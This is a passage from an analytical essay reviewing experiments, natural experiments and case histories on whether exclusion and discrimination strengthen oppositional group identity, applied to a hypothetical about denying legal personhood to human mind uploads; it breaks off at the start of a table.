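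Another reason for caution is that the measure that showed an effect in each experiment showed none in the other. The television experiment also included the identity questionnaire, but the assistant's question had no effect on the answers. The laboratory students also had to recall television shows, this time from the 1990s, but being denied did not affect how well they did. Cheryan and Monin suggest that people who have already proved themselves on one task don't need to do so on the next. That may be right, but luck could also have contributed to these results.

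A second team found the same urge to prove oneself in an experiment on 61 Asian and 53 White participants at a university laboratory (Kuo, Malhotra and Mo, *Social Exclusion and Political Identity*, 2017). An assistant told some of them that the study was only for citizens, and added, "Are you a US citizen? I cannot tell." All participants were later asked to name American politicians. The effect of the assistant's remark on the number of names listed was about six names higher among Asian participants than among White participants.

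The main purpose of the experiment was to see whether exclusion changes people's politics. The researchers combined six measures of attitudes to the parties into an index from 0 to 1, where higher scores favour the Democrats. To separate the sting of exclusion from ordinary rudeness, they subtracted the change among White participants from the change among Asian ones. Their published estimates imply

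(.69 − .59) − (.64 − .67) = .13

so Asian participants who heard the remark were 10 points more favourable to the Democrats than those who did not, while White participants were 3 points less so. Asian participants also became less inclined to think that Republicans represented people like them (18 points by the same method).

The assistant had not mentioned a party. Kuo and colleagues infer that people who felt excluded blamed the party they already regarded as less welcoming. This reaction is more political than listing television shows, and a government might notice it. It also stays within the shared system, since someone who wants a different government for her country still cares about the country.

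The effect looks suspiciously large, however. Kuo and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Even so, the 10-point shift in party identification itself was not significant. They also analysed a national survey of 5,159 Asian Americans, nearly 40 per cent of whom had experienced at least one of six kinds of racial mistreatment, such as an unfair dismissal or a hate crime. Those people were only 3 to 4 points more Democratic than the others on a similar scale. An awkward remark seems unlikely to change people's politics more than losing a job does, so either its effect soon fades or the small experiment overestimated it.

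### Reading about discrimination against others

*Does Perceiving Discrimination Influence Partisanship among U.S. Immigrant Minorities?* (Hopkins, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on the same political question, with 2,528 Asian American and Latino participants in all. In most of them, some participants read a newspaper article about widespread bias against their own group, and the others read about a tortoise called Lonesome George. One experiment replaced the article about bias with a message attacking immigrants from a member of Congress.

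None of the messages significantly affected which party people identified with, or how warmly they felt towards the parties and their candidates. Across the four experiments with students, the average effect on party identification was 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.13. Yet in the fifth experiment's national sample, people who perceived more discrimination against their group leaned more towards the Democrats, with a correlation of about .25. Among the conspiracy theorists, too, a survey found a clear link but a manipulation had no effect. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that partisanship may shape how much discrimination people see.

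They are entitled to conclude that articles like these don't move voters, but the experiments reveal much less about the effect of believing that one's group faces discrimination. In the national sample, the article raised that belief by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Suppose the whole correlation of .25 were causal. The article should then have moved partisanship by

0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 standard deviations

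which is too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. An article can hardly add much to what a Latino adult has learned about discrimination over forty years.

The articles were also about other people. They made readers more convinced that their group suffered discrimination, but had little effect on whether readers felt they suffered it themselves. By contrast, the assistant who could not tell whether someone was a citizen insulted that person directly. This difference may explain why one experiment found a shift and five did not. It also fits the 1999 survey, where identification was associated with having suffered from racism and hardly at all with expecting it in general. But the experiments also differed in size and in many other ways, so nobody can be sure which difference mattered.

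### Insisting, when insisting works

These experiments suggest that people who are denied an identity they value insist on it, try to demonstrate it, and resent whoever doubted them. There is no sign that they adopt another identity instead.

However, the experiments made insisting easy. When the students at Stanford said that they were American, the experimenter let them in, and the assistant in the citizenship experiment said "OK, go ahead". Each denial lasted a few seconds and ended in the person's favour. Joan's upload would be in a different position if a registrar kept turning her away, however many of Joan's pupils she could name. The closest evidence for that case comes from the field. The Ingrian Finns in the previous section, who had moved to Finland as Finns, tended to feel less Finnish when they met more discrimination than they had expected. People may insist on an identity first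 and drift away from it after insisting fails, but no experiment here has followed anyone long enough to find out.

Repeated questioning could also make it harder to hold two identities at once. Albuja (2019) argues this about questions like "where are you really from?" and found that attributing them to prejudice is psychologically harmful. A person can take such a question as clumsy curiosity, answer it and move on, but can't interpret doubt written into a statute that way.

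### Being seen as less than human

People who doubt someone's nationality still see that person as human. A harsher form of rejection is involved in what psychologists call metadehumanisation, the belief that another group regards one's own as less than human. This differs from believing that the other group dislikes one's own, because people who dislike their rivals usually still see them as human.

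Open dehumanisation is not rare. Landry (2020) cites studies in which Hungarians rated Roma, and Israelis rated Palestinians, as closer to a four-legged ancestor than to a fully developed human.

*They See Us As Less Than Human* (Kteily, Hodson and Bruneau, 2016) reports ten studies of how people respond to being dehumanised, with 3,440 participants and covering several real conflicts on three continents. People who believed that another group dehumanised theirs tended to dehumanise that group in return, and through this to support aggression against it. Feeling disliked did not account for the pattern. In one experiment, Americans who learned that Muslims see Americans as fully human came to see Muslims as more human. Another experiment compared the effects of learning that the other group dehumanises one's own and learning that it sees one's own as fully human. The two messages led to different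 levels of dehumanisation, partly because participants wanted to return the other side's opinion and partly because they felt it threatened their identity.

*Ameliorating War's Shadows* reports an experiment in which about 200 people learned either that the other group saw theirs as human or that it did not. Those who heard the worse news dehumanised the other group much more (an average of 5.56 against 3.30), and the message accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation between participants. The message had far less effect on participants with many disturbing memories of war. They dehumanised the other group more whichever message they heard, and good news changed their views only slightly. If this carries over to uploads, apologising to them after years of bad treatment will achieve less than treating them decently from the start.

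These experiments are the best evidence for the half of premise 5 that concerns hostility. They also show that hostility can arise without a new identity, since the participants were already Americans when they heard that Muslims look down on them. But these Americans belonged to a powerful majority, and people who can retaliate may respond differently from uploads who depend on the other side for electricity.

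For that reason, Kteily and Bruneau, in *Backlash*, studied Latinos and Muslims in the United States during the 2016 Republican primaries. Both groups felt heavily dehumanised. Those who felt it more were more inclined to support violent over non-violent collective action, and less willing to help counterterrorism efforts. This suggests that minorities do react with hostility, but the researchers only measured the feeling of being dehumanised and did not manipulate it. A Muslim who is already angry with the government may be more ready to believe that other Americans despise him. People who support violence on a questionnaire may also never commit it.

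Perhaps the most useful result for policy is that the effect is symmetrical, so people who hear that others regard them as human tend to regard those others as human too. A legislature could withhold the vote from uploads because of the copying problem, for example, while still stating that they are people. The Ohio bill instead declares anything it covers nonsentient for all purposes. This evidence suggests that the wording of a refusal could matter a good deal, apart from the rights it takes away.

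### Harm is better established than identity change

The largest collection of experiments on discrimination concerns its effect on mental health. In *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health*, Emmer, Dorn and Mata (2023) pooled 73 studies with 12,097 participants. Each study randomly assigned some people to experience, imagine or think about discrimination and others to a comparison group. Discrimination worsened mental health by 0.30 standard deviations on average, so the typical person in the discrimination group felt worse than about 62 per cent of the comparison group.

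The effect was about twice as large when researchers presented the discrimination as pervasive (0.55) as when they presented it as a single event (0.25). In the 2014 review described earlier, single events made no difference on average, but the newer review, which includes more kinds of experiment, suggests that they do some harm. The harm also tended to be greater for members of marginalised groups (0.34) than for others (0.16), but that difference could be due to chance.

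Anger and hostility responded most, at 0.66. This again supports the part of premise 5 about hostility more than the part about a weaker human identity. However, brief anger in a laboratory is different from lasting hatred of the group that caused it, and the students at Stanford were angry at one experimenter.

Few experiments in this section manipulated rejection and measured identification with the rejected group, and their results differ on when rejection strengthens that identification. It did so among people with piercings, among conspiracy theorists only when the powerful rejected them, and among immigrants and foreign students only when they wanted distance. These results suggest that rejection can strengthen a group identity under some conditions, but nobody yet knows how common those conditions are. Someone could tell a legislature with confidence that excluding uploads would make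 them miserable and angry, but would be guessing which conditions apply if they also predicted that uploads would become a separate people.

### From twenty minutes to a lifetime

Emmer and colleagues think their figures probably understate the real harm. Ethical rules prevent researchers from treating participants as badly as people are treated in everyday life, and most participants were young, educated women. The comparison groups also include people who have already faced discrimination, such as a Black student who reads a neutral article after twenty years in the United States, so the experiments measure only the effect of one more incident.

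Whether such incidents add up depends on how quickly each one wears off. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one refusal raises an upload's identification with other uploads by 0.2 standard deviations, that she meets one refusal a day, and that the effects simply add. If half of each effect fades within an hour, almost nothing is left by the next morning, and her identification never rises by more than 0.2. If half of it takes a week to fade, about 91 per cent survives each day, and the rise eventually levels off at

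0.2 / (1 − 0.91) ≈ 2.2 standard deviations

which would transform her. An experiment that questions people once, a few minutes after the refusal, would find 0.2 in both cases. It cannot tell a mood from the beginning of a new identity.

People may also get used to refusal, or learn to avoid the offices that refuse them, in which case the effects would not simply add up. The small effects in the school panels are some evidence against a figure near 2.2, but the children in those panels experienced little discrimination.

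Legal status also affects whom people marry, where they work and who their neighbours are, and none of this changes when researchers randomise which newspaper article participants read. An upload barred from holding a job or a lease among biological humans would spend her days with other uploads, and might come to identify with them because they were her friends, whether or not she felt rejected.

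## Natural experiments with citizenship, the vote and language bans

Outside the laboratory, voters and legislators decide people's legal status. Comparing the people they accept with those they refuse would be misleading, because the two groups differ from the start. An immigrant who gets a passport probably wanted one more, spoke the language better and made a better impression at the interview, so she might have settled in just as well without it. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, situations no researcher arranged in which something close to chance decides who gets what.

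A close vote can serve as a natural experiment. If 51 per cent of a town's voters accept one applicant for citizenship and 49 per cent accept another, rain on polling day could have reversed both results. Applicants who narrowly win should be similar, on average, to those who narrowly lose, so any large difference between the two groups years later probably comes from the decision. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

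A state border can also stand in for random assignment, though less well. Children in neighbouring counties of Ohio and Michigan grew up in similar towns, but only Ohio banned German from their schools. Because the states differ in other ways, researchers also look at people who had left school before the ban. If the difference between the states is much larger among people young enough to be affected than among these older people, the ban is a likely cause. This reasoning fails if something else happened to the younger group in only one of the states.

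### When the neighbours voted

Until a federal court stopped the practice in 2003, some Swiss municipalities held a secret ballot on each foreign resident who applied for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet that typically described the applicant's country of origin, family, year of arrival, education and job, and how well officials thought she spoke the language and fitted in. If most voters said yes, she became Swiss. This is the natural experiment closest to what Joan's upload would face, because neighbours voted on whether to accept a named person as one of them.

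Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, analysed about 2,400 of these votes in 44 municipalities. Country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received 13 to 15 percentage points more "no" votes than otherwise similar applicants from northern and western Europe, enough to more than double the average risk of rejection. Even applicants described as perfectly fluent in the local dialect had no significant advantage. Voters also became harsher towards Turks and Yugoslavs as those groups grew quickly in the 1990s, and milder towards southern Europeans as their share of the population fell.

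If voters treated uploads the same way, Joan's forty years of teaching in the town would matter less than her being an upload, and refusals would become more common as uploads multiplied.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono (2016), in *Catalyst or Crown*, traced as many of the applicants as they could and interviewed 768 by telephone. They concentrated on 474 whose share of "yes" votes had been within 15 percentage points of 50 per cent. Those who had become Swiss had held citizenship for about 15 years on average. Narrow winners and narrow losers had similar education and backgrounds at the time of the vote. Applicants did not cluster just above 50 per cent, as they might have if some had been able to arrange to win.

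The researchers combined four questions into a social integration scale: whether people planned to stay in Switzerland for good, whether they saw themselves as part of a group that suffers discrimination there, whether they were active in a social club, and whether they read Swiss newspapers or papers from their home country. Sports clubs and ethnic associations did not count, because immigrants can join those without meeting many Swiss people.

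At the 50 per cent line, the average score jumped by about 0.14. This understates the effect of citizenship, because most of the losers applied again and eventually succeeded. Narrowly winning the first vote raised the chance of being a citizen by the time of the survey by only about 28 percentage points. If winning affected people only by making them citizens, the whole jump must come from those 28 in every hundred, so the effect on each of them was

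0.14 / 0.28 = 0.5

which is a full standard deviation on this scale. The two main formal estimates were 0.51 and 0.74. The second compares only people right at the line, so it is less precise.

According to the first method, citizenship moved people about half a point towards planning to stay (on a scale from −1 to 1) and half a point towards reading Swiss newspapers (on a scale from 1 to 5). It made them 28 percentage points less likely to say they belonged to a group that suffers discrimination. Club membership rose by 12 percentage points, but that could be due to chance.

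The Immigration Policy Lab's summary *Catalyst or Crown?* reports a 31 per cent gain in social integration but does not show the calculation. The article's scale has an average of zero, so a percentage increase on it has no clear meaning, and the gain is better expressed in standard deviations.

The applicants whom voters liked least gained the most from citizenship. It raised the score by 0.52 among applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia but by only 0.06 among the rest, and by 0.59 among those born abroad but by only 0.09 among those born in Switzerland, who do not become citizens automatically. Within the disadvantaged groups, people in skilled and unskilled jobs gained about equally. Hainmueller and colleagues take this as a hint that citizenship worked by reducing discrimination rather than by giving people the means to invest in their integration, though these subgroups were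 small. Earlier citizenship also helped more, with about three extra years raising the score by a sixth of a standard deviation.

### What the vote adds

The refused applicants already had permanent residence permits, so they could stay as long as they liked, choose their employers and use the same schools, health care and welfare as citizens. Citizenship would have added the national vote, access to some restricted jobs, full protection against expulsion and a public sign that their neighbours had accepted them. The Swiss results therefore concern people denied only the last step of membership, but an upload without legal personhood would be denied membership from the start.

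Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono (2015), in *Naturalization fosters the long-term political integration of immigrants*, examined the political effects of citizenship on the same applicants. Their scale combined voting in the last federal election, feeling able to influence the government, knowing about Swiss politics, and taking part in politics in other ways. Citizenship raised the score by 0.61, again more than a standard deviation.

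Part of this increase is automatic, since non-citizens cannot vote in federal elections. But about 58 per cent of the new citizens chose to vote, compared with 52 per cent of people who had been Swiss since birth. The new citizens were also more inclined to reject the statement that people like them had no influence on the government, scoring 0.25 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 than the refused applicants' average of 0.44. When asked for the name of the Swiss president and the number of signatures needed for a federal initiative, refused applicants got about 27 per cent of the answers right. Citizenship raised this by 28 percentage points, to about the level of native citizens.

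Citizenship had no clear effect on other political activity, such as contacting a politician, collecting signatures or joining a demonstration. The estimated increase of 12 points could easily have been due to chance. Only 8 per cent of those without citizenship had done any of these things in the past year. This matters for uploads because being refused citizenship had evidently not turned many of these people into campaigners. Unlike the social gains, the political gains were similar for people of different origins and levels of education.

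Foreigners in Norway can vote in local elections after three years of residence, which lets researchers study the effect of voting rights separately from that of citizenship. The elections take place every four years, so someone who arrives a few weeks too late to qualify for one has to wait four years for the next. In *Voting Rights and Immigrant Incorporation*, Jeremy Ferwerda, Henning Finseraas and Johannes Bergh compared immigrants who arrived just before and just after this cut-off. Those who gained the vote early were more likely to vote in later elections, especially if they came from dictatorships or weak democracies.

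Nobody in Norway voted on whether these people belonged, so the result can't come from feeling accepted or rejected. It suggests that early access to the vote has some value in itself, at least in forming a habit. A waiting period for uploads might therefore make them less likely to vote later, though it would weaken the objection that they could copy themselves into a majority. But people can vote regularly without feeling Norwegian, and some may vote because they are angry.

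### Acceptance or refusal?

The Swiss design shows a gap between people who won and people who lost, but not whose attachment to Swiss society changed. Winners may have grown closer to it after being accepted, or losers may have drawn away from it after being refused. This is a serious limitation because the hypothesis about uploads requires that refusal made the losers draw away.

Hainmueller and colleagues think the first is more likely. Refused applicants kept their existing legal rights, and the researchers doubt that disappointment over a vote would last fifteen years. They also tested the alternative by asking people how much they trusted the courts, the local authorities and other people in general. Applicants rejected by their neighbours had good reason to distrust all three, but the estimated effect of citizenship on each answer was close to zero.

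This is good evidence against lasting bitterness, but it doesn't rule out every harm from refusal. About 20 per cent of the whole sample said they belonged to a group that suffers discrimination. For citizenship to lower the share who said this by 28 points, the people who lost and never became citizens must have said it considerably more often than average. The rejection-identification model begins with perceived discrimination, which people may feel without distrusting the courts.

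Refusal could also distort the main calculation, which assumes that losing the first vote mattered only through citizenship. Suppose instead that the insult of losing permanently lowered everyone's score by 0.05, including those who became citizens later. The effect of citizenship itself would then be

(0.14 − 0.05) / 0.28 ≈ 0.32

instead of 0.5. The 0.05 is invented, but even a small lasting injury would account for a good part of the result. It might also be hard to detect if the most aggrieved people had left Switzerland. Narrow winners and losers were about equally likely to be interviewed, which makes this less of a worry.

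The other limitation is that the researchers measured integration and did not ask how Swiss or how Turkish anyone felt. Someone can plan to stay, join the carnival club and read a Zürich newspaper while feeling entirely Turkish. The questions about newspapers and plans to stay come closest to identity, but a person might read a Turkish paper for its football coverage. The Swiss votes are therefore strong evidence that legal acceptance changes people's lives for many years, but much weaker evidence about the loyalties and hostility in premise 5.

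### German Americans under suspicion

Before the First World War, Americans regarded Germans as one of the most respectable immigrant groups. That changed after a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in 1915. When the United States entered the war in 1917, many people became openly hostile. Crowds forced Germans to kiss the flag, the government interned thousands who were not citizens, and a mob in Illinois lynched a German named Robert Prager.

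*How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?* (Fouka 2019) compares changes among German Americans after 1917 with changes among other immigrant groups. Fouka chose outcomes that immigrants controlled themselves, such as what they named their sons, because marrying outside the group also depends on whether outsiders are willing to marry them.

She scored the names of American-born sons from 0 to 100 by how distinctive they were of the father's nationality. Compared with other groups, the names of sons born to German fathers from 1917 onwards became about 6 points less distinctive, or 3 points after allowing for trends that had begun before the war. Six points is roughly the difference between Werner and Carl. From 1917 to 1920, German names lost as much distinctiveness as they had in the ten years before the war.

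Part of this change came from emigration. Many Germans went home, and those who stayed were probably more attached to America. To allow for this, Fouka compared brothers born before and after 1917 in the same families. The effect was smaller, at 2.1 points instead of 4.0, but still clear.

Petitions for citizenship more than doubled. In the four states with suitable records, Germans had filed about 35 petitions per state each year before the war. Afterwards they filed 37 to 40 more per state each year than the trend in other groups would predict. This was a serious step, because applicants had to give up their German citizenship. But only a minority responded this way. The extra petitions came to about 1,400 over nine years, from a population of roughly 25,000 Germans without citizenship.

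Immigrants also changed their own names. George Washington Ochs of Philadelphia asked a court to change his surname to Oakes because he feared that a German name would burden his sons. Among Germans who took the first formal step towards citizenship, the share who had Americanized their first names since arriving rose by 7 to 10 percentage points relative to other immigrants.

Names became less German in states where newspapers reported more harassment of Germans. Fouka warns that this comparison is less reliable, since attitudes in a state may depend on how well its Germans already fitted in. Ferrara and Fishback (2020) found in *Discrimination, Migration, and Economic Outcomes* that some Germans instead fled counties with many war casualties, where hostility had grown most. Those who moved had worse jobs after the war.

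None of this proves that Germans felt less German. A frightened parent might call a boy Henry in public and speak German to him at home. Fouka points out that voters in heavily German areas strongly opposed Franklin Roosevelt in 1936 and 1940, largely because they feared another war with Germany. They may have kept some loyalty to Germany, or they may have remembered what they had suffered in America during the last war.

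### When the state banned German

Cincinnati and Indianapolis had public schools that taught in German for half the day, and churches ran many more German schools. The wartime hostility led Ohio and Indiana to ban German from elementary education in 1919, even in private schools. Neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky did not ban it. Campaigners in Michigan had pushed for a ban about as hard as those in Ohio, so luck probably explains much of the difference in the law. The Supreme Court ended such bans in private schools in 1923.

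Fouka's working paper *Backlash* (2016) examines what happened to the pupils. From nearly 31,000 American-born men who had two German parents and lived near the borders between these states, she found about 14,600 in later censuses. She then compared men young enough to have been at school during the ban with older men, in states with and without a ban.

The ban seems to have backfired. Men of the affected age gave their children more German names, a change about as large as switching from Ted to Adelbert. They were also 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their own group. In a separate sample of men who joined the army between 1940 and 1942, those exposed to the ban were 7 points less likely to have volunteered, a large difference given that only about 13 per cent of men that age in the sample were volunteers. The ban had no significant effect on the sons of Italians, who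 had few ethnic schools to lose. The published version of *Backlash* (2020) reports the same three reactions.

The marriage result is the weakest. In the simplest comparison, the ban appeared to *increase* marriage outside the group, and this reversed only when Fouka allowed for how many potential German partners were available. It was also the only result that did not hold up when she compared it with thousands of imaginary bans assigned at random. All three results come from four states, so some other change in Ohio and Indiana could have affected the same men. The volunteering result remains after allowing for separate trends in each state, at about half the average volunteering rate. It may also reflect reluctance to fight relatives more than reluctance to be American.

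Fouka's explanation is that when schools stopped teaching German culture, parents who cared about it taught more of it at home or sent their children to Sunday school. The details mostly fit this. The effect on names was stronger where Lutherans, who valued German schooling, made up more of the population. It was also stronger where Germans were a small minority and parents could not rely on their children's friends to pass on the culture. When only the father was German, the ban had no clear effect on names and may have made them slightly less German. But sons of these mixed marriages were also less likely to volunteer, which is harder to explain by parents' devotion to German culture. Poorer education doesn't explain the results, since pupils under the ban stayed at school slightly longer.

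Other research on similar laws found no such reaction. Around this time, many states made English the only language of instruction. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, politicians hoped this would break immigrants' loyalty to their old countries and keep out ideas such as Bolshevism. *Did the Americanization Movement Succeed?* (Lleras-Muney and Shertzer, 2015) found that the laws moderately improved the literacy of some foreign-born children, but found no effect on the children's later careers or on measures of social integration. Some of those measures came from the same army enlistment records that Fouka used.

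Both findings can be right. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer studied immigrants of many nationalities, most of whom lacked a large network of schools in their own language, while Fouka studied the group that lost most, in two states that banned its language by name. She also found that the laws had no clear effect on average when children of mixed marriages were included, because the laws widened the differences among people of German descent. A strong reaction in a minority of families could easily go undetected in a national average. Still, the null result is a reason not to expect a backlash from every restrictive law, and Fouka (2023) notes that language policies in nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia sometimes made people more alike.

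### Muslims in the United States and France

The hostility that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 had a different result from the hostility of 1917. Eric Gould and Esteban Klor (2016) used the rise in hate crimes after the attacks to study Muslim immigrants in the United States. According to Fouka's summary of their findings, the backlash reduced intermarriage, women's participation in paid work and knowledge of English.

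Fouka points out that these outcomes depend on other people as well as on the immigrants. A Muslim woman may work less because employers stop hiring her, and marry another Muslim because other men stop asking her out. The results show that hostility left Muslims more separate, but not that they chose to be. English is a better indicator of effort, although people whose neighbours avoid them also get less practice.

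A closer parallel to the Ohio law is France's 2004 ban on pupils wearing headscarves and other conspicuous religious symbols in state schools. In *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (2020), Aala Abdelgadir and Vasiliki Fouka found that the ban reduced Muslim girls' secondary education and affected their later work and family lives. It also made them perceive more discrimination and strengthened both their religious and national identities.

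That last result fits poorly with premise 5. The state barred these girls from expressing part of who they were at school, and they became more attached to their religion without becoming less attached to the nation. Perhaps they reacted like the Asian American students at Stanford, who asserted their American identity when an experimenter doubted it. But this is only one law, and pupils could still attend school as French citizens if they took the headscarf off, whereas an upload has nothing it can remove to become acceptable to the registrar.

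### Why people reacted in opposite ways

German Americans became less visibly German in response to wartime hostility, but the language ban led some of their children to become more visibly German. Any explanation has to account for both reactions, and preferably for the Muslims' reaction as well.

Perhaps people assimilate when doing so will end their trouble, an idea close to what psychologists call permeability. Fouka favours this explanation for the wartime results. Harassers often wanted proof of loyalty, so Germans could protect themselves by buying war bonds or keeping quiet about the Kaiser. They also looked and sounded enough like other Americans to pass under a new name. Muslims after 2001 could not pass as easily, and no proof of loyalty would have stopped a stranger from attacking them over a headscarf. This explains the difference between Germans and Muslims quite well, but not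 the difference between Fouka's two studies, because the boys whose schools stopped teaching German could pass as ordinary Americans at least as easily as their parents could.

Who does the rejecting might matter instead, but this explanation fails too often to be much use on its own. Ohio's and France's bans came from the state, while much of the harassment in 1917 came from neighbours. This would fit the experiment on conspiracy theorists, in which only discrimination by the powerful strengthened identification. But the federal government also interned Germans, and President Wilson told Congress to crush disloyal immigrants, yet Germans responded by applying for citizenship. Private people committed most of the hate crimes after 2001, and Muslims still became more separate. In the Swiss votes, neighbours exercised the state's power to grant citizenship, and the people they refused did not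 distrust the authorities any more than the people they accepted.

The difference between visible behaviour and felt identity can't explain the studies' opposite results, because both of Fouka's studies used children's names. It does matter for interpreting them. Names and petitions are public, so Germans may have been hiding in 1917 rather than changing, and their private loyalties may have changed less than their sons' names. Timing might explain more of the disagreement. A father who named a son in 1918 had to think about the mob, while a man who had lost his German lessons as a boy usually named his own children years later, when a German name was much less dangerous. People could then suppress an identity while hostility lasts and express it afterwards, but names did not become more German again during the 1920s, after the danger had mostly passed.

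The best clue is that different people reacted to each event. During the war, Germans who had lived in America longer, had become citizens or had married outside the group were more likely to give their children American names. The reaction to the school ban was strongest in families with two German parents and in counties with many Lutherans. Pressure may therefore lead people who are already partly assimilated to assimilate further, while those with a strong identity of their own defend it. Ethier and Deaux found a similar pattern among Hispanic students they followed through their first year at university. This would also explain why Lleras-Muney and Shertzer found no average effect, but no one has tested it by applying both kinds of pressure to the same people.

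If this is right, Joan's upload would start out like the well-established Germans. She has a human name, a human husband and no upload culture to protect, so she would probably try to pass as human, perhaps by dealing with the bank over the telephone without mentioning the server. Officials might see very few people admitting to being uploads and conclude that uploads were not discontented. A backlash like the one in Ohio would require uploads to have something of their own that a legislature could take away, and the first uploads would have had little time to create it.

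## Case histories of oppositional identity

Most of the refusals in the previous section lasted a few years or withheld only the last step of membership. The evidence on longer refusals comes mainly from the histories of particular peoples. Writers have cited three of these as cases of refusal turning into opposition: Black Americans, the children of immigrants in California, and the Russian speakers whom Latvia and Estonia left without citizenship in 1991. There was less opposition in all three cases than their reputation suggests.

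A case history can show that something is possible or refute a general rule. One excluded people that stayed peaceful disproves the claim that exclusion always leads to revolt. Case histories can't show how often exclusion leads to opposition, because nobody picked the cases at random. Scholars tend to write about groups that stayed distinct and angry, while groups that dropped their name and married into the majority leave less to write about. It is also impossible to rerun a people's history without the exclusion to see whether the opposition would have appeared anyway.

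### "Acting white"

The best-known case is the oppositional culture thesis, which the anthropologists Signithia Fordham and John Ogbu published in 1986 to explain how Black American teenagers behaved at school. Ogbu had already argued that Black Americans were a "castelike minority". Fordham (1985) summarises his reasoning in *Black Students' School Success*. White Americans brought Black people into the society by force and then kept them under a "job ceiling", in work that needed little education and paid little for it. Older children saw that schooling would not get them far and stopped working at it. Their parents distrusted schools that white people controlled. Over generations, Black Americans developed an identity that included elements directly opposed to white culture, and they defended these elements with strong feeling.

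Fordham added an account of how the group enforces this identity. White Americans had long held every Black person responsible for what any one of them did. After Nat Turner's slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, for example, the authorities restricted Black people who had nothing to do with it. Black Americans turned this assumption that they were all alike into a source of unity. They came to treat one another as a kind of family and commonly called one another "brother" and "sister". To be a member in good standing, a person must have African ancestry and also show loyalty, which only other Black Americans can judge.

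A student who behaves like a white person risks her place in the family. The students Fordham studied in Washington listed many ways to "act white", including speaking standard English, getting good grades, being on time, camping, visiting the Smithsonian museums and going to a Rolling Stones concert. This would be a full oppositional identity, since the students regard punctuality and good grades as white. Uploads in a similar position might accuse an upload who got married of "acting biological".

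The evidence was thin for such a large claim. According to Education Week (1987), Fordham and Ogbu observed and interviewed 33 students at one high school over a year. Fordham's draft opens with a newspaper story that fits the thesis poorly. A Black boy in the fifth grade wrote an outstanding essay about squirrels, his white teacher did not believe he had written it, and he decided never to try again. He withdrew from an institution that had insulted him, which he could have done without a group's support, and no classmate had accused him of acting white.

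Fordham later objected in an essay for the Center for American Progress that people had misrepresented the theory, which she had meant to explain how Black children succeed at school. Most later research has tested the popular version, in which Black students fail because their friends despise success.

### What the large surveys found

In 1998 James Ainsworth-Darnell and Douglas Downey tested the thesis on almost 17,000 tenth-graders from a national survey. Black students expressed more favourable attitudes to school than white students did, and expected education to do more for their careers. Their teachers rated them as making less effort, so they may have approved of school in principle but done less about it in practice. Even so, their answers contradict the thesis that they reject the value of schooling itself.

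Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig used the same survey to examine whether good students suffered socially. High achievers of both races were more popular than low achievers, and if anything the advantage was greater among Black students.

Fryer and Torelli (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of 'Acting White'*, pointed out a weakness in that result, which is that the survey had asked teenagers whether other people saw them as popular. Few unpopular teenagers will say so. Fryer and Torelli instead used a study of about 90,000 students in 175 schools, who had each named up to ten friends. They gave every student a popularity score proportional to the total score of the same-race students who had named her:

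score of student *i* = constant × sum of the scores of same-race students who name *i*

The definition is circular, since everyone's score depends on everyone else's, but a computer can find the set of scores that satisfies all the equations. A student gains more from being named by someone popular than by someone with no friends.

White students' popularity rose with their grades, while Black students' popularity rose slightly up to an average of 3.5 out of 4, then fell. Among students with a 4.0, Black students had 1.5 fewer same-race friends than white students, and Hispanic students had three fewer. Fryer and Torelli also report that, among Black students, a one standard deviation increase in grades was associated with a decrease in popularity of about 0.10 standard deviations. This is presumably relative to white students, since most Black students' popularity rose with their grades.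 The effect was about three times as large among students with averages above 3.5.

So Fordham and Ogbu had noticed something real, at least among the best students, but their explanation fits the evidence less well. Fryer and Torelli found no such effect in mainly Black schools, where a culture opposed to schooling should be strongest because nearly everyone would share it, even though the school in Washington was mainly Black. The effect was largest in schools where fewer than a fifth of the students were Black. Fryer and Torelli suggest that classmates read top grades as a sign that someone could soon leave the group for something better, and so might not be a loyal friend. On this account, the pressure arises because some members can leave the group, so it should not arise where nobody can.

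Friendship counts can't prove that students were ridiculed, because a Black student in advanced classes with few other Black students will meet fewer potential Black friends. Fryer and Torelli found that neither the supply of students with similar grades nor friendships with other races fully explained the gap, but their published article, *An empirical analysis of 'acting white'* (2010), calls the differences only "potentially important". It also finds that the earlier, more optimistic results change when researchers use a finer measure of achievement.

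Similar teasing occurs in groups with very different histories. Fryer and Torelli cite a study of Italian immigrants in Boston, who called ambitious boys "mobiles" and "sissies". The descendants of Italian immigrants have since largely merged into the American mainstream, so this kind of pressure does not have to last.

### Proposition 187

In November 1994, 59 per cent of Californian voters approved Proposition 187, which would have denied public schooling, social services and health care to immigrants without legal status. It would also have required schools to check the status of pupils and their parents. Courts kept it from taking effect, but many people of Mexican descent, including those with legal status, saw it as an attack on them.

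By chance, Alejandro Portes and Rubén Rumbaut had begun a study of immigrants' children two years earlier. They surveyed 5,262 pupils aged about 14 in San Diego and the Miami area in 1992, and surveyed 82 per cent of them again in 1995 (Rumbaut, 1999, *Transformations*). Both times, they asked the pupils to write down what they called themselves. In San Diego, the share who chose only a national origin, such as "Mexican" or "Filipino", rose from 32 to 48 per cent, while the share who chose labels like "Mexican-American" fell from 43 to 30 per cent.

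Reactive ethnicity is Rumbaut's term for an ethnic identity that grows stronger in response to threat or exclusion. *Reaping What You Sow* (Rumbaut, 2008) gives the example of Stephanie Bernal, a high-school senior with one Latin and one Anglo parent, who had called herself a "mixed chocolate swirl". She joined her school's campaign against the measure, and said that when its members met they spoke Spanish and felt good about being Mexican. Her account, including the comfort she found in the group, is close to what the rejection-identification model predicts, although she also had a campaign to join.

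The figures for the two largest groups in San Diego, Mexicans and Filipinos, make the case look weaker. These are the percentages of pupils who chose each kind of label, from the tables in *Transformations*. Nearly all the Mexican and Filipino pupils in the tables lived in San Diego.

| Label | Mexican, 1992 | Mexican, 1995 | Filipino, 1992 | Filipino, 1995 |
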